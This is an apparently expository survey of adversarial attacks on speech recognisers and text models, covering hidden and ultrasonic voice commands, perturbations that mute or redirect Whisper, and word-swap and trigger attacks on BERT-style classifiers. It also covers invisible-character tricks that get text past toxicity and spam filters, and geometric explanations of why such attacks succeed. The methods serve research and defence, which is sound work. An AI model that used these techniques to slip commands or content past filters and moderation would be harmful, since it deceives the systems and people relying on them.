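A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. Many recognisers cut it into short frames and apply a fixed calculation, the Mel-frequency cepstral (MFC) transform, which keeps the dominant frequencies in each frame and discards much of the rest. A model then predicts which speech sounds or letters the frames contain. DeepSpeech, the target of several early attacks, uses 50 frames per second. For each frame, its neural network assigns a probability to each letter, a space and a blank. The network is recurrent, so its output for one frame also depends on earlier frames.

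The training data don't show when each letter is spoken. DeepSpeech therefore uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which accepts any timing. CTC turns a row of frame labels into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting blanks. With three frames, and "_" for a blank, the word "hi" can come from hhi, hii, hi_, h_i or _hi. The probability of "hi" is the total probability of these five rows, and the CTC loss is minus the logarithm of that total. The loss is 0.69 when the total is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

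An attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular sentence has to make it produce every letter in the correct order, without knowing in advance which frame of audio should produce which letter. People are also good at hearing faint added noise. In 2017 the best targeted attack could only make a recogniser produce phrases that sounded like the original.

### Noise to people, commands to phones

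Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, avoided some of these difficulties by making new sounds instead of altering existing recordings. They wanted sounds that people would take for noise but a phone would carry out as commands.

Their black-box attack put a spoken command through the MFC transform and turned the result back into sound. This removed much of what people use to understand speech but recognisers ignore. They played the results to two phones running Google's recogniser, about three metres from the loudspeakers and with background noise, and asked people online to transcribe them. The table gives the share of attempts in which the phones or the people understood the command:

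| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The researchers had thought their version of "call 911" was unintelligible, but people understood it slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps because the phrase is so familiar to Americans.

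Their white-box attack, on an open-source recogniser called CMU Sphinx, was much harder for people to understand. Only one of listeners' 377 transcriptions of the white-box commands had the right meaning. The attack squeezed each speech sound into about four frames, where normal speech might take a dozen. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 attempts from a loudspeaker half a metre away. However, that command took 32 hours to make, because the computer had to play and record the sound repeatedly to allow for distortion by the loudspeaker and microphone.

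Under the stricter definition of adversarial examples, hidden commands don't count. They are closer to the "fooling images" of 2014.

### Ultrasound

*DolphinAttack* (2017) describes a way to send commands that people can't hear, by shifting a voice signal up to ultrasonic frequencies before playing it. A microphone's response is not perfectly proportional to the sound that reaches it, and this distortion creates new frequencies, including the differences between those present. Tones of 25,000 and 26,000 hertz, for example, produce a faint tone of 1,000 hertz inside the device. The same distortion turns the ultrasonic voice signal back into ordinary speech, and a filter then removes the ultrasound but leaves the speech. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports that such an attack succeeded every time on an Android phone 3 metres away and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away.

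The recogniser is working correctly here, because the signal from the microphone does contain a spoken command. A more robust model would therefore not help, but a better microphone or filter might.

### Any recording, any sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that a small change to almost any recording could make DeepSpeech transcribe it as a sentence of their choice. They adapted their earlier attack on image classifiers. For a recording x and a chosen sentence t, the attack tries to

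- minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·CTC-loss(x + δ, t)
- subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Whenever the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit τ and continues until it can find no quieter solution. The limit is in decibels, a logarithmic measure of loudness:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

This measure compares the perturbation's peak amplitude with the recording's, so it is the ℓ∞ norm on a different scale. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

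Carlini and Wagner, with full knowledge of the DeepSpeech model, tried to make it transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong sentences. Every attempt succeeded, with every letter matching the target. The average perturbation was −31 dB, or about a thirty-fifth of the recording's peak, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Each extra letter in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing at all took less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as sentences took about −20 dB.

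Carlini and Wagner also found evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. One step of the fast gradient sign method could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell quickly at first in the direction of that step, but soon levelled off. They conclude that linearity does not hold for audio. That may be too broad, since producing an exact sentence is much harder than causing a wrong label. The gradient was accurate for small changes to the recording, but the smallest change that produced the chosen sentence was too large to find in one step.

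None of these examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Even a little random noise could spoil the quietest ones. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived such noise, or MP3 compression, but the perturbations had to be about 10 or 15 dB louder.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Careful listeners could also hear the perturbations. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, dealt with this by using masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression relies on it too. From the original recording, one can calculate a masking threshold for each moment and frequency, below which people should not notice an added sound. The attack then minimises

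loss(f(x + δ), t) + α · average of max(p − θ, 0)

where p is the loudness of the perturbation at a given frequency, θ is the masking threshold there, and α sets how much audibility counts. If the threshold is 40 dB, a perturbation of 35 dB costs nothing and one of 46 dB costs 6. The perturbation can therefore be fairly loud where the speech covers it, but must be very quiet elsewhere. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had used the same idea against Kaldi, a recogniser that is only partly a neural network.

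Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 recordings so that Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google, transcribed every one as exactly the sentence they had chosen. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without a mistake.

They then recruited 80 people online to listen with headphones, as often as they liked. Each person did one of three tests:

| What listeners did | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
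|---|---|---|---|
| Reported background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the altered version | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged a recording identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Someone who hears a single masked recording is thus hardly more likely to report noise than someone who hears an unaltered one. When people could compare both versions, they did somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

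To make examples that would work over loudspeakers, Qin and colleagues averaged the loss over many simulated rooms with different sizes and echoes, as Athalye's group had averaged over camera angles. In 100 new simulated rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor the masked ones worked. Examples trained for rooms succeeded over 60% of the time, and those that also used masking succeeded about half the time. But 83% of listeners heard noise in the examples that combined both methods, compared with 6% for clean recordings. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not fully work when played through real loudspeakers.

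Other attacks did work in real rooms. *Imperio* (2019) reports success against partly neural recognisers from several metres away, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. The attack did not require measuring the room, because training on simulated echoes worked better than training on measured ones. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, used masking and simulated rooms from the start of the search instead of adding them afterwards. As with images, it has been much easier to make examples that are either imperceptible or physically robust than examples that are both.

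### Whisper and random noise

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a family of recognisers trained on about 680,000 hours of varied speech, which cope very well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether they also resist attack. The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The adversarial perturbations had a ten-thousandth of the energy of the speech (40 dB below it), while the random noise had as much energy as the speech. SpeechBrain is a recogniser trained on far less data.

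| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Whisper small is somewhat larger than SpeechBrain and handles random noise much better, but it did almost as badly under attack. Training on a huge and varied dataset evidently makes a model more robust to random noise but not much more robust to attacks. Whisper large did better on both, but it still got about a third of the words wrong after a nearly inaudible change.

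Olivier and Raj also made every size of Whisper transcribe "OK Google, browse to evil.com", succeeding on 9 to 17 of the 17 recordings they tried. Multilingual versions identify the language before they transcribe, and this step was easy to fool. Fooling it pushed the error rate for Armenian and Lithuanian above 100%. Randomised smoothing cut the error rate of an attacked Whisper base model from 90.3% to 35.6% but raised it on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. All of these tests used digital files.

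Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, found a sound that can stop Whisper from transcribing speech. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker, and they searched for a short sound that would make it produce this marker immediately. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, is quieter than typical speech and probably resembles static. When they added it to the start of test recordings, each of eight Whisper models returned an empty transcript for more than 97% of them. Random sounds of the same length had no effect. Most of the recordings that Whisper still transcribed were long, and it left out many of their words. Someone could use such a sound to get hateful speech past automatic moderation, or to protect a private conversation from automatic transcription.

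The sound also worked on other collections of English speech. It was less reliable when Whisper was translating. Each model needed its own sound unless Raina and colleagues trained one to work on several models. They thought it unlikely that a sound would work on a model not used in its training.

### Why targeted attacks rarely transfer

An attacker who can't see a recogniser's parameters would have to rely on transfer. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) describes a test meant to make transfer as easy as possible, in which the target sentence was the recogniser's second or third most likely transcription. For example, the attack might have to change "Mary had a little lamb" to "Mary belittled a lamb". *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) puts the transfer rate found in earlier work at approximately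 0%, even between recognisers trained in the same way on the same data.

To find out why, they trained toy recognisers on the spoken digits one to nine and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| MFC transform replaced by trainable layers | 60% |
| Recurrent network replaced by a convolutional layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
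| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

Sound itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the transfer rate fell to 19% when Abdullah and colleagues trained the same model on pictures of digits. Having to get a sequence right matters much more. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding on ImageNet that targeted examples made for a single network almost never transferred either. But Abdullah and colleagues' models were tiny, and when they made similar changes to DeepSpeech, the rate stayed at zero. They expected real recognisers to remain resistant.

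Later that year, *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) reported an exception. Many newer recognisers first learn from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of recordings, which is called self-supervised learning. The researchers made 85 targeted examples using two such models and tried them on twelve others. Six models pretrained on similar speech correctly transcribed between 50% and 81% of the target words. The rate was about 20% for two models pretrained on other data, and under 8% for four models without self-supervised pretraining.

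Olivier and colleagues suggest that for an attack with a more precise target to transfer, the two models must have learned more of the same patterns. A chosen sentence is a very precise target, since there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words. They tested part of this idea on CIFAR-10 images by specifying the network's top few labels in order, not just the first. As the list grew, transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, while the attack still worked over 95% of the time on the original network. In speech recognition, when the target was only to add the word "But" to the start of a sentence, 18% of examples transferred between models that had not been pretrained to predict sound. Their explanation for the effect of this pretraining is more speculative. A model that has to predict the sound itself may need to learn nearly all the patterns in speech, whereas one trained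 only to transcribe can rely on any subset sufficient for that task. They did not measure how much the patterns learned by different models overlap.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) attributes poor transfer more to the perturbations, arguing that they fit one model too closely. It cites an attack hidden in music that transferred from Kaldi to the commercial recogniser iFlytek after the attack's designers had made it robust to random noise. Olivier and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, since their examples transferred much better when they randomly switched off parts of the surrogate model during the attack. But switching parts off did not help with models that lacked self-supervised pretraining, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

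*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) notes that existing attacks still often transfer poorly from one recogniser to another. It proposes altering a self-supervised model's internal description of the speech, then turning the altered description back into sound. The hope is that different recognisers respond to the same features of speech even when they respond differently to small changes in the waveform.

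### Attacking live speech

Most of these attacks need the whole recording in advance, so they can't disrupt a conversation as it happens. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can. It transcribes up to four seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the speaker's next words, and produces three seconds of interference to play over the coming speech. The processing takes about 0.6 seconds. On recordings of read speech, the system raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a self-supervised recogniser, from 2% to as much as 35.6%, about three times the effect of the best earlier attack of this kind.

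The highest figure assumes no delay between listening and interfering, which a real attacker could not achieve. People might well hear the interference, which had a hundredth of the energy of the speech, a hundred times as much as in Olivier and Raj's 40 dB tests. With no delay, the system even did better than a gradient attack that had the complete recording. An attacker with the complete recording does not need to guess the next words, so the gradient attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

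## Text classifiers and question answering, 2016 to 2022

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, as images and sound can. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no word partway between "good" and "nice", and changing "good" to "bad" reverses a review. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, point out that the standard image attacks alter many pixels slightly, which can't be done to the words of a sentence. Since an altered text can't look the same as the original, researchers usually required it to have the same meaning.

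Spammers in 2003 faced similar restrictions, but they only had to outweigh a sum of word scores. By 2016 the leading text classifiers were neural networks that took word order and context into account, and attackers could use gradients and automatic searches. An early attack by Papernot's group that year replaced as few words as possible. Alzantot and colleagues note that it ignored meaning and produced incoherent text.

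### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem by adding a sentence to the text without changing the rest. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. SQuAD's main measure, the F1 score, gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. The best system at the time scored 84.7, and people scored 91.2.

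The attack builds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it:

1. Change some words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
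4. Pay people online to correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. The attack adds each one separately to the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. One paragraph, for example, described John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A model correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

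Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models, twelve of which they had not used while designing the attack. They also gave the questions to people, taking the majority answer of three:

| Paragraph | Average F1, sixteen models | F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The most damaging added sentence | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The added sentences mislead people less than the last row suggests. The attack counts the worst result across several versions of each question, and at least one group is likely to make a mistake on one of them. Only 27.3% of the errors people made under attack came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models the researchers studied most closely.

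A second version of the attack added ten words without regard for grammar, choosing them by repeatedly querying the model. The resulting gibberish cut the average F1 of those four models to 6.7. It was much less effective against models it wasn't made for, whose F1 mostly stayed around 50, while the grammatical sentences transferred well between models.

These models treated a sentence that merely shared words with the question as equivalent to one that answered it. Jia and Liang call this overstability, and their analysis of the errors supports it. The attack failed more often when the question was short, so that changing a word or two left little overlap, and when a phrase from the question appeared word for word in the original paragraph. Overstability is almost the opposite of the weakness in image classifiers, which give different answers to two pictures that people see as the same.

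Retraining seemed to help at first. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence, without human corrections, to every training paragraph and retrained one of the models. They then tested it on a variant of the attack that put the sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| Test paragraphs | F1, normal training | F1, training with added sentences |
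|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Original attack | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Variant attack | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The variant changed both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, so the test can't show which mattered more. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes two responses: a more varied version of the attack, meant to stop models from learning such shortcuts, and SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the given paragraph doesn't answer.

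### Estimating the best swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient on text after all. (Their co-author Daniel Lowd had studied good-word attacks on spam filters in 2005.) A model that works letter by letter receives each letter as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is there and a 0 for every other. Replacing letter a with letter b at position i therefore lowers one number by 1 and raises another by 1. If J is the loss, the swap should change it by about

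∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

If the slope for "P" at some position is 1.5 and the slope for the "d" now there is 0.2, swapping them should raise the loss by about 1.3. The attack makes the swap with the largest difference. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible swap, whereas testing each one on a 200-letter text with a 70-symbol alphabet would require running the model nearly 14,000 times. The estimate is rough because slopes describe the effect of tiny changes, and a swap is a large change. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and pursues the ten most promising series of swaps in parallel.

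HotFlip attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. In a story about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, HotFlip caused errors with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original stories to 85.71% on the altered ones. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

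Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way such a model computes a word's representation from its letters. A misspelling's representation can end up near that of the wrong word. "Loral", for instance, was closer to "moral" and "coral" than to "local". But readers notice misspellings, and, as *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out, a simple spell checker can correct them before the text reaches the model.

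Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the same formula to choose whole-word swaps. To protect the meaning, they allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and close in meaning by a numerical measure. With one or two swaps per review, they could make a film-review classifier misclassify only 41 texts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### One phrase for every text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used HotFlip's estimate to find a short phrase that would fool a model when added to any text, much as a universal perturbation does with photographs. The attack looks for the trigger t_adv that minimises

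E[L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))]

where ỹ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, L is the loss for that answer, and E is the average over texts t. The search starts from "the the the". For each position, it looks for the word whose embedding e′ (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) makes (e′ − e)·∇L as low as possible, where e is the current word's embedding and ∇L is the gradient averaged over a batch of texts.

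The search excluded words of praise and criticism and found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this phrase to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On SQuAD, adding "its time about january 2014 when may did british" to a paragraph made a model answer "january 2014" to nearly half of the questions about when something happened.

Adding one word was enough to make models fail at textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of second sentences that did follow. One model's accuracy on them fell from 89.49% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, which had not been used to find the word, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. The trigger words matched known biases in SNLI, the training dataset, where certain words go with certain labels.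 Models trained on the same data can learn the same associations, which helps explain why the attack worked on both. "Nobody" was similar to the good words that got spam past filters, because it also exploited a link between a word and a label.

A prefix found by a similar search made GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text. Researchers later used similar optimised strings against chat models. Most triggers are easy to spot, however. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can detect phrases as ungrammatical as "zoning tapping fiennes", and describes an attempt to generate more natural ones.

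### Swapping synonyms

Other attacks replaced words with synonyms to keep the text natural. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's confidence scores. It makes 60 altered versions of a text, combines the most successful ones, replaces another word in each result, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Candidate words must be close in meaning to the original, and a language model discards those that don't fit the sentence. The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, and on 70% of entailment examples, which are much shorter. In one review, it replaced "terrible acting, terrible plot" with "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar changes. The classifier went from 78.0% confidence that the review was negative to 59.8% confidence that it was positive.

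TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is faster because it first works out which words matter. If F(X) is the model's score for the correct label of text X, the importance of word w is

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

with an extra term if deleting the word changes the model's answer. The attack then goes through the words in order of importance and tries up to 50 synonyms for each.

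Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "a slow and tedious film" is a negative review. Without "slow" its confidence is 80%, and without "tedious" it is 55%, so their importance scores are 0.10 and 0.35. TextFooler starts with "tedious". Replacing it with "boring" gives 88%, "monotonous" gives 62% and "laborious" gives 44%. Below 50% the classifier's answer becomes "positive", so the attack stops at "a slow and laborious film". If no synonym had been enough, it would have kept the most damaging one and gone on to "slow". (The numbers are invented, but TextFooler did reverse a real classifier's verdict on a review by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".)

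Jin and colleagues attacked several kinds of model, including a recurrent network and BERT, one of the first widely used pretrained language models. Such models learn from a huge amount of ordinary text before being trained on a particular task.

| Texts | Recurrent network, before and after | BERT, before and after | Words changed (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% |
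| Long film reviews | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% |

BERT was only slightly harder to fool. The attack depended on choosing which words to change. When the researchers changed the same share of words in short reviews but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of them correctly. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack on those reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%, and Alzantot and colleagues had found no benefit from such training.

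### Do the examples keep their meaning?

Both groups asked people to check their examples. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 92.3% of people's answers matched the sentiment of the original review. Jin and colleagues' judges gave a short review and its altered version the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). TextFooler had changed one description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike",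 so a classifier would be right to label the new version negative. The attacks also increased the number of errors found by a grammar checker in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic algorithm's.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler with stricter rules. They added the grammar checker and raised the required similarity for words and for whole sentences to levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning was intact. The attack's success rate against BERT collapsed:

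| Texts | Original rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity rule made the most difference. Without it, the success rate on short film reviews rose again to 52.9%. Searching more thoroughly with the genetic algorithm barely helped. Under the strict rules, it succeeded on 12.0% of these reviews and needed about 4,400 queries per review instead of 27.

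This is a serious objection to the headline figures, since most of the reported successes depended on lax rules. The result is consistent with the 2% that Ebrahimi and colleagues had found under their own strict rules. But it doesn't show that BERT was robust, and some of the remaining errors are baffling. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films". The attack could only swap single words, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle careful paraphrases. They also grant that some attackers can work under looser rules; spam, for example, hardly needs perfect grammar.

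### Characters that nobody can see

There is one way to alter a text imperceptibly. Computers store text as a series of numbers, and different series can look identical on screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this:

- Insert characters with no width, which take up no space on the screen.
- Replace letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs), such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a".
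- Store characters in a different order, with hidden marks that make the screen show them in the right one.
- Insert extra letters, each followed by a backspace that removes it from view but not from the stored text.

A language model receives text as the numbers stored for its characters. A program called a tokeniser first divides the text into words or parts of words from a fixed list. A hidden character in the middle of a word may split it into unfamiliar pieces, and a word with a Cyrillic letter may not be on the list.

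Adding a few letters and backspaces to "You are a coward and a fool" lowered its score on a toxic-comment detector from 96.8% to 8.2%. Another sentence appeared to readers as an instruction to send money to account 1234, but a translation program gave the account number as 4321 in French. Boucher and colleagues found effective changes with an evolutionary search that needed only the models' outputs. All eight systems they tested, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, were vulnerable to at least three of the four methods.

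Criminals were already using such tricks. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company discovered in 2018 that senders of phishing emails were putting zero-width characters into malicious web addresses to get them past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. Boucher and colleagues mention that developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed the same trick, also in 2018, after finding it in blackmail emails.

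As with ultrasonic commands, the problem arises before the input reaches the model, so a defender can fix much of it there. A program can normalise the text by deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alikes with ordinary letters. It can also draw the text as an image and read it back with character recognition, which keeps only what a person would see. Pixel attacks can't be removed with similar rules because no fixed list could cover all the possible perturbations. But deleting invisible characters can damage Arabic and Hebrew texts, which sometimes need hidden direction marks, and character recognition takes extra computation.

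*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that uses a table of look-alike letters, because Unicode's standard normalisation treats Cyrillic and Latin letters as different characters. The paper reports that normalising incoming texts worked well, but that also normalising the training texts made the detector worse, because it then had no disguised examples to learn from.

### Pretrained models since BERT

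Recent tests suggest that pretrained models can learn to cope with visible changes while remaining vulnerable to hidden ones. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, altered 300 spam text messages and tried them on phone apps and on models of their own. Visible changes affected at most one character in each common spam word or replaced the word with a similar one. The researchers also sent messages between real phones to check which hidden changes survived delivery. Zero-width characters and look-alikes did, but reordering didn't. The table shows how much of the spam three of the systems caught:

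| System | Unaltered | Spaces inside words | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 41.2% |
| Public RoBERTa model | 99.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% |
| The researchers' BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 41.3% |

RoBERTa is a later version of BERT, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why the researchers' model withstood the added spaces. Their training data, which included spam up to 2024, may have helped. Random forests, SVMs and other older classifiers trained on the same messages caught less than 20% of the spam under every attack. Adversarial training protected well against changes similar to those used in training, but much less well against look-alike letters if the training didn't include them. Salman and colleagues got better results by blocking a message if any of several different models flagged it, but this also blocked more legitimate messages.

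*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found a similar pattern in a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text. The detector handled paraphrases well, but replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes cut its detection rate from 100% to 59%. Replacing more made almost no further difference.

Large language models do better with look-alike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models can often recognise a look-alike and treat it as the original. But most of them, including Google's Gemini, failed to identify one variant of the numeral 7 that people can read easily.

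## Explanations from geometry, data and computation, 2017 to 2026

After many defences failed, some theorists asked whether adversarial examples are hard to avoid because of the task itself, rather than a flaw in neural networks. Different theorists blamed the geometry of high-dimensional space, a shortage of training data, the time it takes to find a robust classifier, and the size of the model.

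### Why most points are close to an error

The geometric argument relies on a fact called concentration of measure. For a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.045 in 500. If the lower half of the sphere is expanded to include every point within 0.1 of it, the enlarged region covers 55% of the sphere in three dimensions. In 500 dimensions it covers about 99%, because hardly any point is more than 0.1 above the equator. According to a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, any region that covers half the sphere grows at least as much as a half-sphere does when expanded by the same distance.

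Small regions grow quickly too. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Making the classifier ten thousand times more accurate only doubles the distance.

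Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem in which a classifier had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they attacked it by following the gradient, moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step so that the correct answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors.

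A simpler network shows how such high accuracy can coexist with nearby errors. Its score amounts to Σ αᵢzᵢ² − 1, where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and a positive score means "outer sphere". The network is right everywhere if all 500 values of αᵢ lie between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the wrong values average out, but an attacker can cause an error by turning the point towards the directions with the worst values. Training the same network on 50 million points brought all 500 values into the range and left no adversarial examples.

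For three network designs, Gilmer and colleagues found that the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. So on this problem, a network can become much harder to fool only by becoming more accurate. Every error also lay on one of the spheres, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples exist only away from real data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that these errors are avoidable. It builds a classifier that small changes don't fool, using the fact that two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, compared with 1.84 on the outer sphere.

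### Bounds for any classifier

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any data that is concentrated in this sense. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, then about half of all inputs lie close to an error, and applying the same property to that half shows that almost all inputs do. If an input consists of n independent parts, for example, an attacker typically needs to change only about √n of them to cause an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) showed that an attacker can also find such changes in polynomial time.

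Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images to some class, then a random image from that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

Here U measures how tightly the class is packed. It is 1 if the images are spread evenly over all possible images and higher if they are concentrated in a small part of that space. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. An ε of 1 is small for a photograph of 150,528 numbers, since opposite corners of the space are 388 apart.

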